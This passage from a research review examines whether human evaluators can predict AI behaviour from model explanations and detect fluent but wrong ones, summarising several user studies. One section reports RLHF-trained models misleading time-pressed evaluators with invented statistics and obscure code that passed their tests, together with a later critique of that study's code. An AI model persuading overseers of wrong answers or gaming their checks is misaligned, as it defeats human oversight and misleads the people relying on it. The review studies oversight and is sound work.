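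For some participants, the highlight covered exactly the right part of the line. For others, the researchers moved it sideways so that it overlapped with only 85%, 70% or 55% of that part. Each person predicted the AI's choice for 20 graphs, learning the correct answer after each one, and then for another 20 without feedback. Afterwards, they described the pattern they thought the AI was using.

| Overlap with the right part | Participants | Correct predictions in the test | Participants who named the pattern |
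|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Guessing would give 50%, so people with the two least accurate highlights had learned almost nothing they could use. The difference between 100% and 85% is uncertain and could be anywhere from zero to 15 points. Every group had highlights, so we also cannot tell whether the misplaced ones misled people or just failed to help.

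The averages hide a split among the 51 people with fully correct highlights. Of these, 23 got at least 80% of their predictions right, while many of the others stayed close to chance. In the 70% and 55% groups, nobody got more than 75% right. Across the whole study, 23 people described only the highlight when asked about the pattern and didn't mention the line beneath it, so some may never have understood what the colours were for.

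People who predicted the AI's answers well often could not describe what it was doing. Of the 23 who did so after seeing correct highlights, 12 named the AI's pattern, nine named a different one and two reported none. The shape of a wandering line is hard to put into words, so the other 11 may have been like Ylikoski's plumber, who can repair a cistern but explains it badly. Or they may have learned which shapes went with which class without recognising this as the AI's rule.

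People's ratings of their own understanding fell much less than their performance. In the group with correct highlights, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 40% in the 70% group and 37% in the 55% group. Ratings were modestly correlated with accuracy when the highlights were fully correct (0.28 to 0.43), but the correlations were mostly close to zero otherwise. Weak correlations are partly to be expected in groups that were close to guessing, because the differences between their scores are mostly luck. But scores in the 85% group still varied widely, and most of the ratings were barely related to those scores. Even a slightly wrong explanation may therefore make people poor judges of their own understanding. The study did not test written explanations, in which people might notice errors more easily.

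### Dolphins and starfish

Researchers also test language models' explanations of their own answers by measuring counterfactual simulatability, which is how well someone who reads a model's explanation can predict what the model will do on related inputs. Chen and colleagues developed the test for yes-or-no questions in 2024, and *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended it to longer answers.

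They illustrate the idea with a model that is asked whether dolphins swim. It answers yes and explains that all aquatic animals swim. A reader should then expect it to answer yes when asked about starfish, even if she knows that starfish crawl, because her task is to predict the model's answer. If the model answers no, its explanation has misled her about how it behaves, even though both of its answers are right.

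An explanation gets two scores. Precision is the share of these predictions that turn out to be right. Suppose the explanation leads the reader to expect a yes for tuna, otters, starfish and corals, but the model answers yes only for tuna and otters. The precision is 2/4, or 0.5. If the model had instead explained that dolphins swim by beating their tails up and down, she might have been able to predict only its answers about whales and porpoises, with a precision of 1. That explanation is more reliable but applies to fewer cases. The second score, generality, captures this. It is

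generality = 1 − average similarity between the inputs the explanation applies to.

Nobody can predict the exact words of a longer answer, so Limpijankit and colleagues divide an explanation into separate points and measure precision, the share of those points that appear in the model's next answer. For example, a model might explain that it summarises a news story by giving the main event, the date, the place and a quotation. If another story contains all four and the model's summary leaves out only the quotation, the precision is 0.75.

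GPT-4 Turbo did well on news summaries, with a precision of 0.81 when the explanation came before the answer and 0.89 when it came after. On medical advice, its precision was 0.51 and 0.59, respectively. Its medical explanations also applied to a narrower range of cases, with a generality of 0.20 to 0.26, compared with about 0.5 for the summaries. A larger test of three models, with GPT-4 Turbo as the grader, showed much the same pattern.

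The low medical scores do not necessarily mean that the model explained its advice badly, since new information can change what the right advice is. The model might tell someone with chest pain during exercise to warm up properly, but if she adds that she has started taking a caffeine supplement, it may rightly advise her to stop taking it. GPT-4 Turbo also had trouble preparing the medical test. It correctly divided only 57% of the explanations into points, and only 52 of the 90 new questions it wrote contained everything they needed.

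The high scores for summaries are also weaker evidence of understanding than they seem. Most readers would expect a summary to include the main event even without an explanation, and the study had no comparison condition without explanations. Its annotators also checked whether points from the explanation appeared in the next answer instead of making predictions themselves, so the scores measure what an ideal reader could have inferred.

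In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 volunteers saw a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and predicted its answer to a related question, first without its explanation of the first answer and then with it. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. This gain is too small to firmly support Hong and Roth's conclusion that explanations help people anticipate the model's behaviour. It is safer to conclude that the explanations made people much more confident and may have made them slightly more accurate, though some of the added confidence may have come from answering the same question a second time.

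The explanations helped most when they stated a rule that also applied to the new question, but they sometimes misled people. In one case, GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant replaced a correct prediction with a wrong one after inferring that it would judge police officers to be in danger. When language models made the predictions, explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker model by about 30 percentage points and that of a stronger one by about 15. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* also used models as readers, so its encouraging result may not apply to people.

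### Does predicting correct people's ratings?

People can do well on a prediction test without understanding the system. Some of Hong and Roth's participants assumed that GPT-4 would give the same answer again, which worked well when the second question was almost the same as the first. Asking people to state the rule has the opposite problem. In Baer's results, it would have failed almost half of the people who predicted well. The two tests measure different abilities, and someone who needs to know when to override a program may only need to predict what it will do.

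Making predictions does not seem to be enough to correct people's ratings of their own understanding. In both of Chromik's groups, average ratings hardly changed after the prediction test, and if anything rose slightly. Ratings fell when participants saw their own answers beside the program's, along with their score out of eight. Until then, a participant who had misunderstood the program could answer all eight questions without noticing the mistake, much like the people who drew a bicycle chain round both wheels.

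Feedback does not always work either. Baer's participants learned the correct answer after each of their first 20 predictions, yet more than a third of those with the worst highlights agreed that they understood the AI. This may be because they had to keep their own score, whereas Chromik's participants saw a total. Baer's participants also made another 20 predictions without feedback before rating themselves, so they may have assumed they had improved.

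A low score may also make people too modest. In *The influence of general knowledge test performance on self-ratings*, people who took a hard quiz lowered their estimates of their intelligence and memory as well as their knowledge. Some of the drop in self-ratings in Chromik's study may likewise have been a general reaction to doing badly. However, participants who made fewer correct predictions tended to lower their ratings more, which suggests they were also responding to how many they got right. Online participants lowered their ratings even when they got five out of eight right, well above the average, while supervised participants who got four right did not.

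Most participants thought the exercise had helped them judge their own understanding, including 85% of the supervised group. One of them said he would understand the program much better if he did the task again, but he was not tested again.

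## Whether evaluators can tell when a fluent explanation is wrong

Evaluators usually have to decide whether to accept a model's answer rather than predict what the model will do next. For example, someone whose toilet hisses all night may ask a chatbot for the cause, read a clear explanation of how a float can sit too high, and adjust the float when the actual problem is a leaking flapper. Approving a wrong answer or explanation is called a false acceptance. Feeling that they understand an explanation does little to protect readers from this mistake.

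### Persuading and informing

An explanation persuades if it makes people more likely to accept an answer, whether it is right or wrong. It informs if it widens the gap between how often they accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. The figures in this table are invented.

| What evaluators see | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
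| Answer with explanation A | 75% | 55% | 20 points |
| Answer with explanation B | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
| Answer with explanation C | 85% | 45% | 40 points |

An explanation can persuade evaluators, inform them, or do both. When it does both, evaluators are better at telling right answers from wrong ones than they were without it, but they also approve more wrong answers.

Overall accuracy can hide the difference between persuading evaluators and informing them. If half the answers are right, evaluators judge 60% of all answers correctly with explanation A, the same as with no explanation. If 90% are right, A raises their score from 60% to 72%, because it leads them to accept more answers and most answers are right. Researchers studying a very accurate model could therefore mistake persuasion for information.

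Signal detection theory separates the two effects more exactly. If *R* and *W* are the shares of right and wrong answers that people accept, then

*d*′ = *z*(*R*) − *z*(*W*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*R*) + *z*(*W*)],

where *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve, with 50% at zero. A higher *d*′ means that people tell right from wrong better, and a lower *c* means that they accept more readily. Explanation A hardly changes *d*′, which goes from 0.51 to 0.55, but lowers *c* from 0 to −0.40. Explanation B raises *d*′ to 1.05 and leaves *c* at 0.

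### Exam problems

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recruited high-school graduates who knew enough science to follow an explanation but probably not enough to solve the problem themselves. Each person saw eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had answered four correctly and four incorrectly, and participants earned a bonus each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right.

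The study had five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answers. Each of the others also saw either R1's reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer that another model wrote afterwards, or arguments both for and against the answer.

| Group | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
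| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments raised acceptance whether or not the answer was right, and that only two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures fit this conclusion poorly. People who read the traces accepted about as many wrong answers as people who saw only the answers, but many more right ones, so the gap between the two acceptance rates widened as much as it did with two-sided arguments. One-sided arguments came closest to persuading people regardless of correctness, because they raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, but they raised acceptance of right answers more.

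The two-sided arguments produced the fewest false acceptances, which matters if approving a wrong answer is the worse mistake. But each percentage comes from only about 100 judgments. Even if we treat these as independent, the fall from 54.2% to 46.9% is about one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance, and the study is too small to rank the four kinds of explanation.

Palod and colleagues also calculated what they call false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was 47.3% for people who saw only the answers, higher than in any group that read an explanation. The researchers attribute this to the participants' limited knowledge, which gave them little basis for judging an answer by itself. That is plausible, but it also means that the explanations gave participants something useful.

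### Trivia questions, with and without sources

A larger experiment provides better evidence of persuasion. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people eight yes-or-no questions about obscure facts, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictitious AI system called Theta answered half of them correctly. Its answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The researchers generated the explanations by asking ChatGPT to justify the right answer and then the wrong one.

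| What Theta provided | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 points |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 points |

The negative differences arose because Kim and colleagues kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. The wrong answers to these questions often seemed more plausible than the right ones.

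Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. The increase was larger for right answers, but the researchers do not report a significant difference between the two increases, so the safer reading is that the explanations persuaded participants without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Participants' ratings of how well Theta justified its answer were nearly the same for right answers (5.52 out of 7) and wrong ones (5.51), which supports this reading.

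Explanations also reduced the share of participants who wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask, from 65.3% when Theta gave only a wrong answer to 27.6% when it gave an explanation as well. But asking might not have helped much. In a preliminary study, 16 people could question ChatGPT freely, and they ended up agreeing with nine of its 13 wrong first answers. When the researchers then suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT why it might be wrong, people changed their answers in only three of 47 tasks.

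Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, yet 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. Those who did rejected Theta's wrong answers 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% when people had links but didn't open them. Some of this difference may be because careful people are more likely to click. Adding an explanation to the sources brought agreement with wrong answers back up to 76.9%, almost as high as without sources.

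Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The answer about Brazil was yes, but its explanation put the country's population at around 213 million and the continent's at around 430 million, which makes Brazil's share slightly less than half. People still agreed with 69.7% of these contradictory answers, compared with 83.3% of the wrong answers with consistent explanations. Some readers evidently noticed the contradictions, and several mentioned the Brazilian figures afterwards. The contradictions arose by chance in three questions, so part of the difference may come from the questions themselves.

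### Law-admission questions

Explanations seem to have been much more useful in an experiment reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). Eighty science and engineering students answered ten multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, with help from ChatGPT-5. The researchers chose the questions so that the model was right on six and wrong on four.

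Students who saw only the model's answers agreed with 62.5% of the right ones, while those who also read its explanations agreed with 89.2%. Recovery from wrong answers, as Cohen and colleagues call it, rose from 27.5% to 47.5%. Explanations based on a commercial study guide raised agreement only to 68.3% and recovery to 36.2%. Students who read the model's explanations got 72.5% of all the questions right and were the only group to do better than the model, which got 60%.

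These explanations seem to have both persuaded and informed students, like explanation C in the invented table, but the higher recovery rate doesn't necessarily mean that false acceptance fell. To recover, a student had to reject the model's wrong answer and also pick the right one from the remaining three. Suppose 60% of students in both groups rejected the wrong answer. If about 46% of them then picked the right one without an explanation, and about 79% did with one, recovery would rise from 27.5% to 47.5% with no change in false acceptance. The published rates show only that false acceptance was at most 72.5% without the explanations and 52.5% with them.

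The explanations may also have included reasons to choose the right answer. Cohen and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two on each of the four options, along with its confidence in each, and showed students the explanations unedited. If the model chose B when the answer was C, a student could probably still read why C might fit the argument. This format is closer to Palod's arguments for and against than to a defence of one answer, so the two studies may conflict less than they seem to.

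The paper reports the same test result for the differences in recovery as for the differences in overall accuracy, so one of them is probably a mistake. With 80 judgments in each group, a 20-point rise is still more than two and a half standard errors, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The experiment supports the claim that explanations can help people correct a model's mistakes, but it does not show how often people would have spotted those mistakes if they had only had to say yes or no.

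### Does it help if readers can check the reasoning?

An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each sentence of the explanation against the argument in the question. Kim's participants could not check the population of Brazil without opening a source, and Palod and colleagues deliberately chose people who would struggle to verify the answers. Whether an explanation informs or persuades people may therefore depend on whether they can check it.

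Some of Kim's results fit this idea. Readers agreed less with wrong answers when the explanation came with a source or contained a contradiction. A source gives readers something to check the explanation against, and a contradiction lets them check one part against another.

The visual puzzles that Cohen and colleagues used in two other experiments fit it less well. Each puzzle is a grid of shapes that follow a rule, and the solver chooses the missing panel. Everything needed to check an explanation is in view. In one experiment, 27 students first answered alone, then saw an AI's answer, and finally saw an explanation, either in words or as a coloured map of the parts of the picture that had influenced the answer. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after they saw the answer, and 48.8% after they saw the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer but rose when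 they saw the explanation.

In the other experiment, students who read explanations by Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 16.2% of its wrong answers. Those who saw another program's probability estimate for each option recovered from 37.5%. The differences between the groups were not quite statistically significant, but the explanations showed no sign of helping people find errors.

Being able to check an explanation in principle is evidently not enough. A reader who is told that the number of dots increases along each row has to look back at the grid and count them, and may instead accept the sentence because it sounds right. Cohen and colleagues suggest that turning words into shapes takes extra effort, whereas an LSAT question and its explanation are both in words. They also point out that the experiments used different models and explanations of different quality. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had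 trouble counting the shapes in some puzzles, and the researchers had to supply the counts.

In Palod's study, participants who said they could not solve a problem judged 58.9% of the answers correctly when they read the trace, compared with 46.7% when they saw only the answer. They could hardly have checked the physics, so they may have relied on other signs of error. When readers called a trace unhelpful, they accepted only 35.6% of the answers. Most of the answers with such traces were wrong, so the readers were right 66.7% of the time. A trace can include false starts and second thoughts that a polished explanation leaves out, so polishing may remove evidence that even a reader with little knowledge could have used.

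None of these experiments varied only how easily people could check an explanation. An experimenter could give two groups the same explanation of why a cistern is hissing and let only one group lift the lid. If the explanation blames a float set too high, that group could check the water level, while the other would have to judge the explanation by how convincing it sounds.

### When ratings become training

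When evaluators approve wrong answers, their mistakes can affect what models produce later, because developers train models on people's ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare a model's answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their judgements. Developers then train the first model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If people often approve wrong answers that sound convincing, this process may favour sounding convincing over being right.

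Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that this had happened. They used two different reward models to train models to answer questions about long passages, and they trained another model to write programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer and the argument for it. Ten students of computing or electronics had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

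Training hardly improved the models' accuracy, but people accepted a much larger share of their wrong answers. That share rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in the first reading experiment, from 46.7% to 70.2% in the second, and from 29.6% to 47.9% for programs. After the models were trained, people in the first reading experiment misjudged 58.5% of all answers, more than the 50% expected from random guessing.

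The evaluators' comments help explain why they accepted wrong answers. One trained model supported a false answer about academic publishing with invented statistics, and an evaluator cited those statistics as a reason to agree. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to read, so evaluators relied on a few simple tests. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set.

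In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report serious bugs in the original paper's code. The training program cut off most of each passage before the model received it. By their estimate, this left too little information to answer 86 to 88% of the questions. The reward model received none of the passage, so it had no way to check which answer was right and could reward only how good the argument sounded. When they reran the original set-up, the trained models each gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

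They also found that the program had cut off roughly a third of the programming problems and limited the length of the solutions. The length limit may have encouraged the dense code that people found hard to read.

Chandna and colleagues corrected one of the two reading experiments by giving both models the whole passage, switching to a newer language model that could handle it, and having the model reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the passage again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore depended on more than one detail of the set-up.

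Wen's team replied that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design, meant to simulate poor supervision. They argued that real evaluators have too little time to check a long article for every answer, that popular training software often cuts off long texts, and that many companies may lack the computing power to avoid this. They also pointed out that they had never instructed the models to deceive people or explicitly rewarded them for it.

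The reply is fair about the reward model, since the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or somewhat under 4,000 words, and hardly anyone could read that in three minutes. It is less convincing about the model that had to answer the questions, which could still read the whole passage even though a hurried evaluator may skip most of it. The original paper also presented the training as standard practice and did not mention cutting the passages.

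The critique does not change the finding that people under time pressure approved many false arguments and faulty programs, however the models came to produce them. But the experiments no longer give good evidence that ordinary training causes this, at least when the model has enough information to find the right answer. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows whether people would catch the wrong answers that the corrected model still gave. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and question only whether this experiment shows how strong that incentive is.

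### Experienced teachers and a biology video

People with relevant experience might do better than readers recruited online. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with university degrees and teaching experience watched 12 teaching videos and scored each from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had secretly changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points, and analysed 26 of these planted errors.

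The teachers caught 44% of the errors, meaning that they rated their agreement with the wrong score as 1 or 2 out of 5. They gave the same low ratings to 10% of the correct scores, so they could distinguish correct scores from wrong ones to some extent. They caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors, which were the largest possible.

The teachers also had advantages that most evaluators lack. The researchers had warned them that the AI could be wrong, and they had already scored the same videos, so a badly wrong score should often have conflicted with their own. But people can reasonably disagree about whether a video is too fast for beginners. The teachers' first scores agreed only moderately with one another, although the researchers left out planted errors where there was no clear consensus.

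The errors that teachers missed did little harm here, because the teachers seldom changed their own scores. They revised 21% of their scores where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was right. Only 17% of the revisions on planted errors moved towards the false score. An evaluator who has already formed an opinion can ignore bad advice without recognising that it is bad, but someone who asks a chatbot how a lock works usually has no prior opinion to rely on.

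The teachers had to judge an explanation containing a mistake that nobody had planted. One video placed the copying of DNA in the first phase of meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. Cells copy their DNA before meiosis begins. All 12 teachers accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they first rated the video, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. Their experience helped them assess the teaching, but they needed some knowledge of biology to catch this error. This is a single case, which Dong and colleagues chose to illustrate their system's strengths, but it is the closest the study comes to showing people accept a fluent, wrong explanation under ordinary conditions.

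### Models as judges

The AI judge did notice the mistake about DNA, so using one model to check another's explanations could help where evaluators lack knowledge. But models can also be persuaded.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, had 14 models judge answers to questions about charts, medical images and other pictures, which the judges could always see. Adding an ordinary justification raised the average share of wrong answers they accepted from 57.6% to 70.3%, and of right answers from 76.7% to 87.4%. This is close to explanation A in the invented table. The average *c* fell by 0.39, while *d*′ showed no clear change.

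Arguments that used deliberate persuasion techniques, such as threats, were on average no more effective than plain justifications. Empty text formatted as an explanation made the judges slightly stricter, so they were responding to the justifications' claims about the answer. Two of the newer models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, did not become more lenient in the main test, although Luna did with a separate set of pictures.

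Judging research is harder still, because there is often no picture or answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. On 92 pairs, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another experienced researcher. Random guessing would score 50%, give or take about five points. The researchers had discussed their disagreements and then scored the proposals again, and the benchmark kept only judgments they felt strongly about. Because the benchmark measures agreement with experts, a model could lose points for preferring a proposal that would have turned out better.

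### Do people who overrate their understanding miss more errors?

The illusion of explanatory depth could affect evaluators in two opposite ways. Someone who wrongly thinks she understands how cisterns work may accept a false account because it seems to match what she knows, or reject a true one because it conflicts with her own mistaken idea.

None of the experiments described here measured both how much evaluators overrated their understanding of a subject and how well they caught errors in explanations of it, though some came close. In the visual puzzles, students who were least confident in their own answer adopted a conflicting answer from the AI 81.8% of the time, compared with 35.9% for the most confident. Confidence may therefore help people reject the AI's wrong answers, but it also makes them more likely to reject correct ones.

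In Palod's study, people who thought they might solve a problem with more time judged bare answers about as accurately as people who said they could not solve it (47.4% and 46.7% correct). Nobody tested whether the first group could have solved the problems. When people said that a trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they had accepted 86.7% of the answers but judged only 55.8% correctly. They rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called it helpful because they had already accepted the answer.

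A study could link the two by using devices whose faults have known causes. In the first session, participants would predict how many of ten questions they could answer about faults in a cistern, a lock or a zipper, then try to answer them without learning their scores. The difference between their predicted and actual scores would show how much they overestimated their understanding.

A few weeks later, participants would judge a model's answers about other faults in the same devices. Half the answers would be wrong, and half would come with an explanation, so that the researchers could separate how much explanations persuade from how much they inform. Each wrong explanation would be as long and as clear as the right one but have one false step, such as a float that opens the valve as the water rises. Participants who reject an explanation would also have to mark the false step, because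 otherwise someone who distrusts every answer would seem very good at finding errors.

The analysis would have to separate overestimation from ignorance, because people who know little about locks have more room to overestimate their knowledge and will also miss more errors about locks. The researchers should compare people who know equally little, such as two who each answered four questions correctly after one had predicted five and the other nine. If the one who predicted nine accepts more false explanations, overestimating her understanding may be part of the reason. The researchers should also compare each person's judgments across devices, because someone who overrates her understanding of everything may differ from other people in many ways.

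That would still be only an association. To test for a cause, the researchers could randomly assign people to write one of three things just before judging: an explanation of the same device, an explanation of an unrelated device, or a familiar recipe. Explaining should lower people's opinion of their own understanding, and the unrelated device would show how much of the effect comes from the general loss of confidence that the Waterloo thesis describes. To have a good chance of detecting a ten-point difference in false acceptance, the researchers would need about 390 judgments of wrong answers in each group, about four times as many as Palod and colleagues had. They would need still more because judgments by the same person tend to be alike.

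If people who have just tried to explain how a cistern works reject more false explanations of it without rejecting more true ones, the exercise has made them better evaluators. If they reject more of both, it has only made them more suspicious. Any improvement might come from remembering what they know rather than from realizing how little they understand, so the researchers should check whether the people whose ratings of their own understanding fell furthest also improved most.
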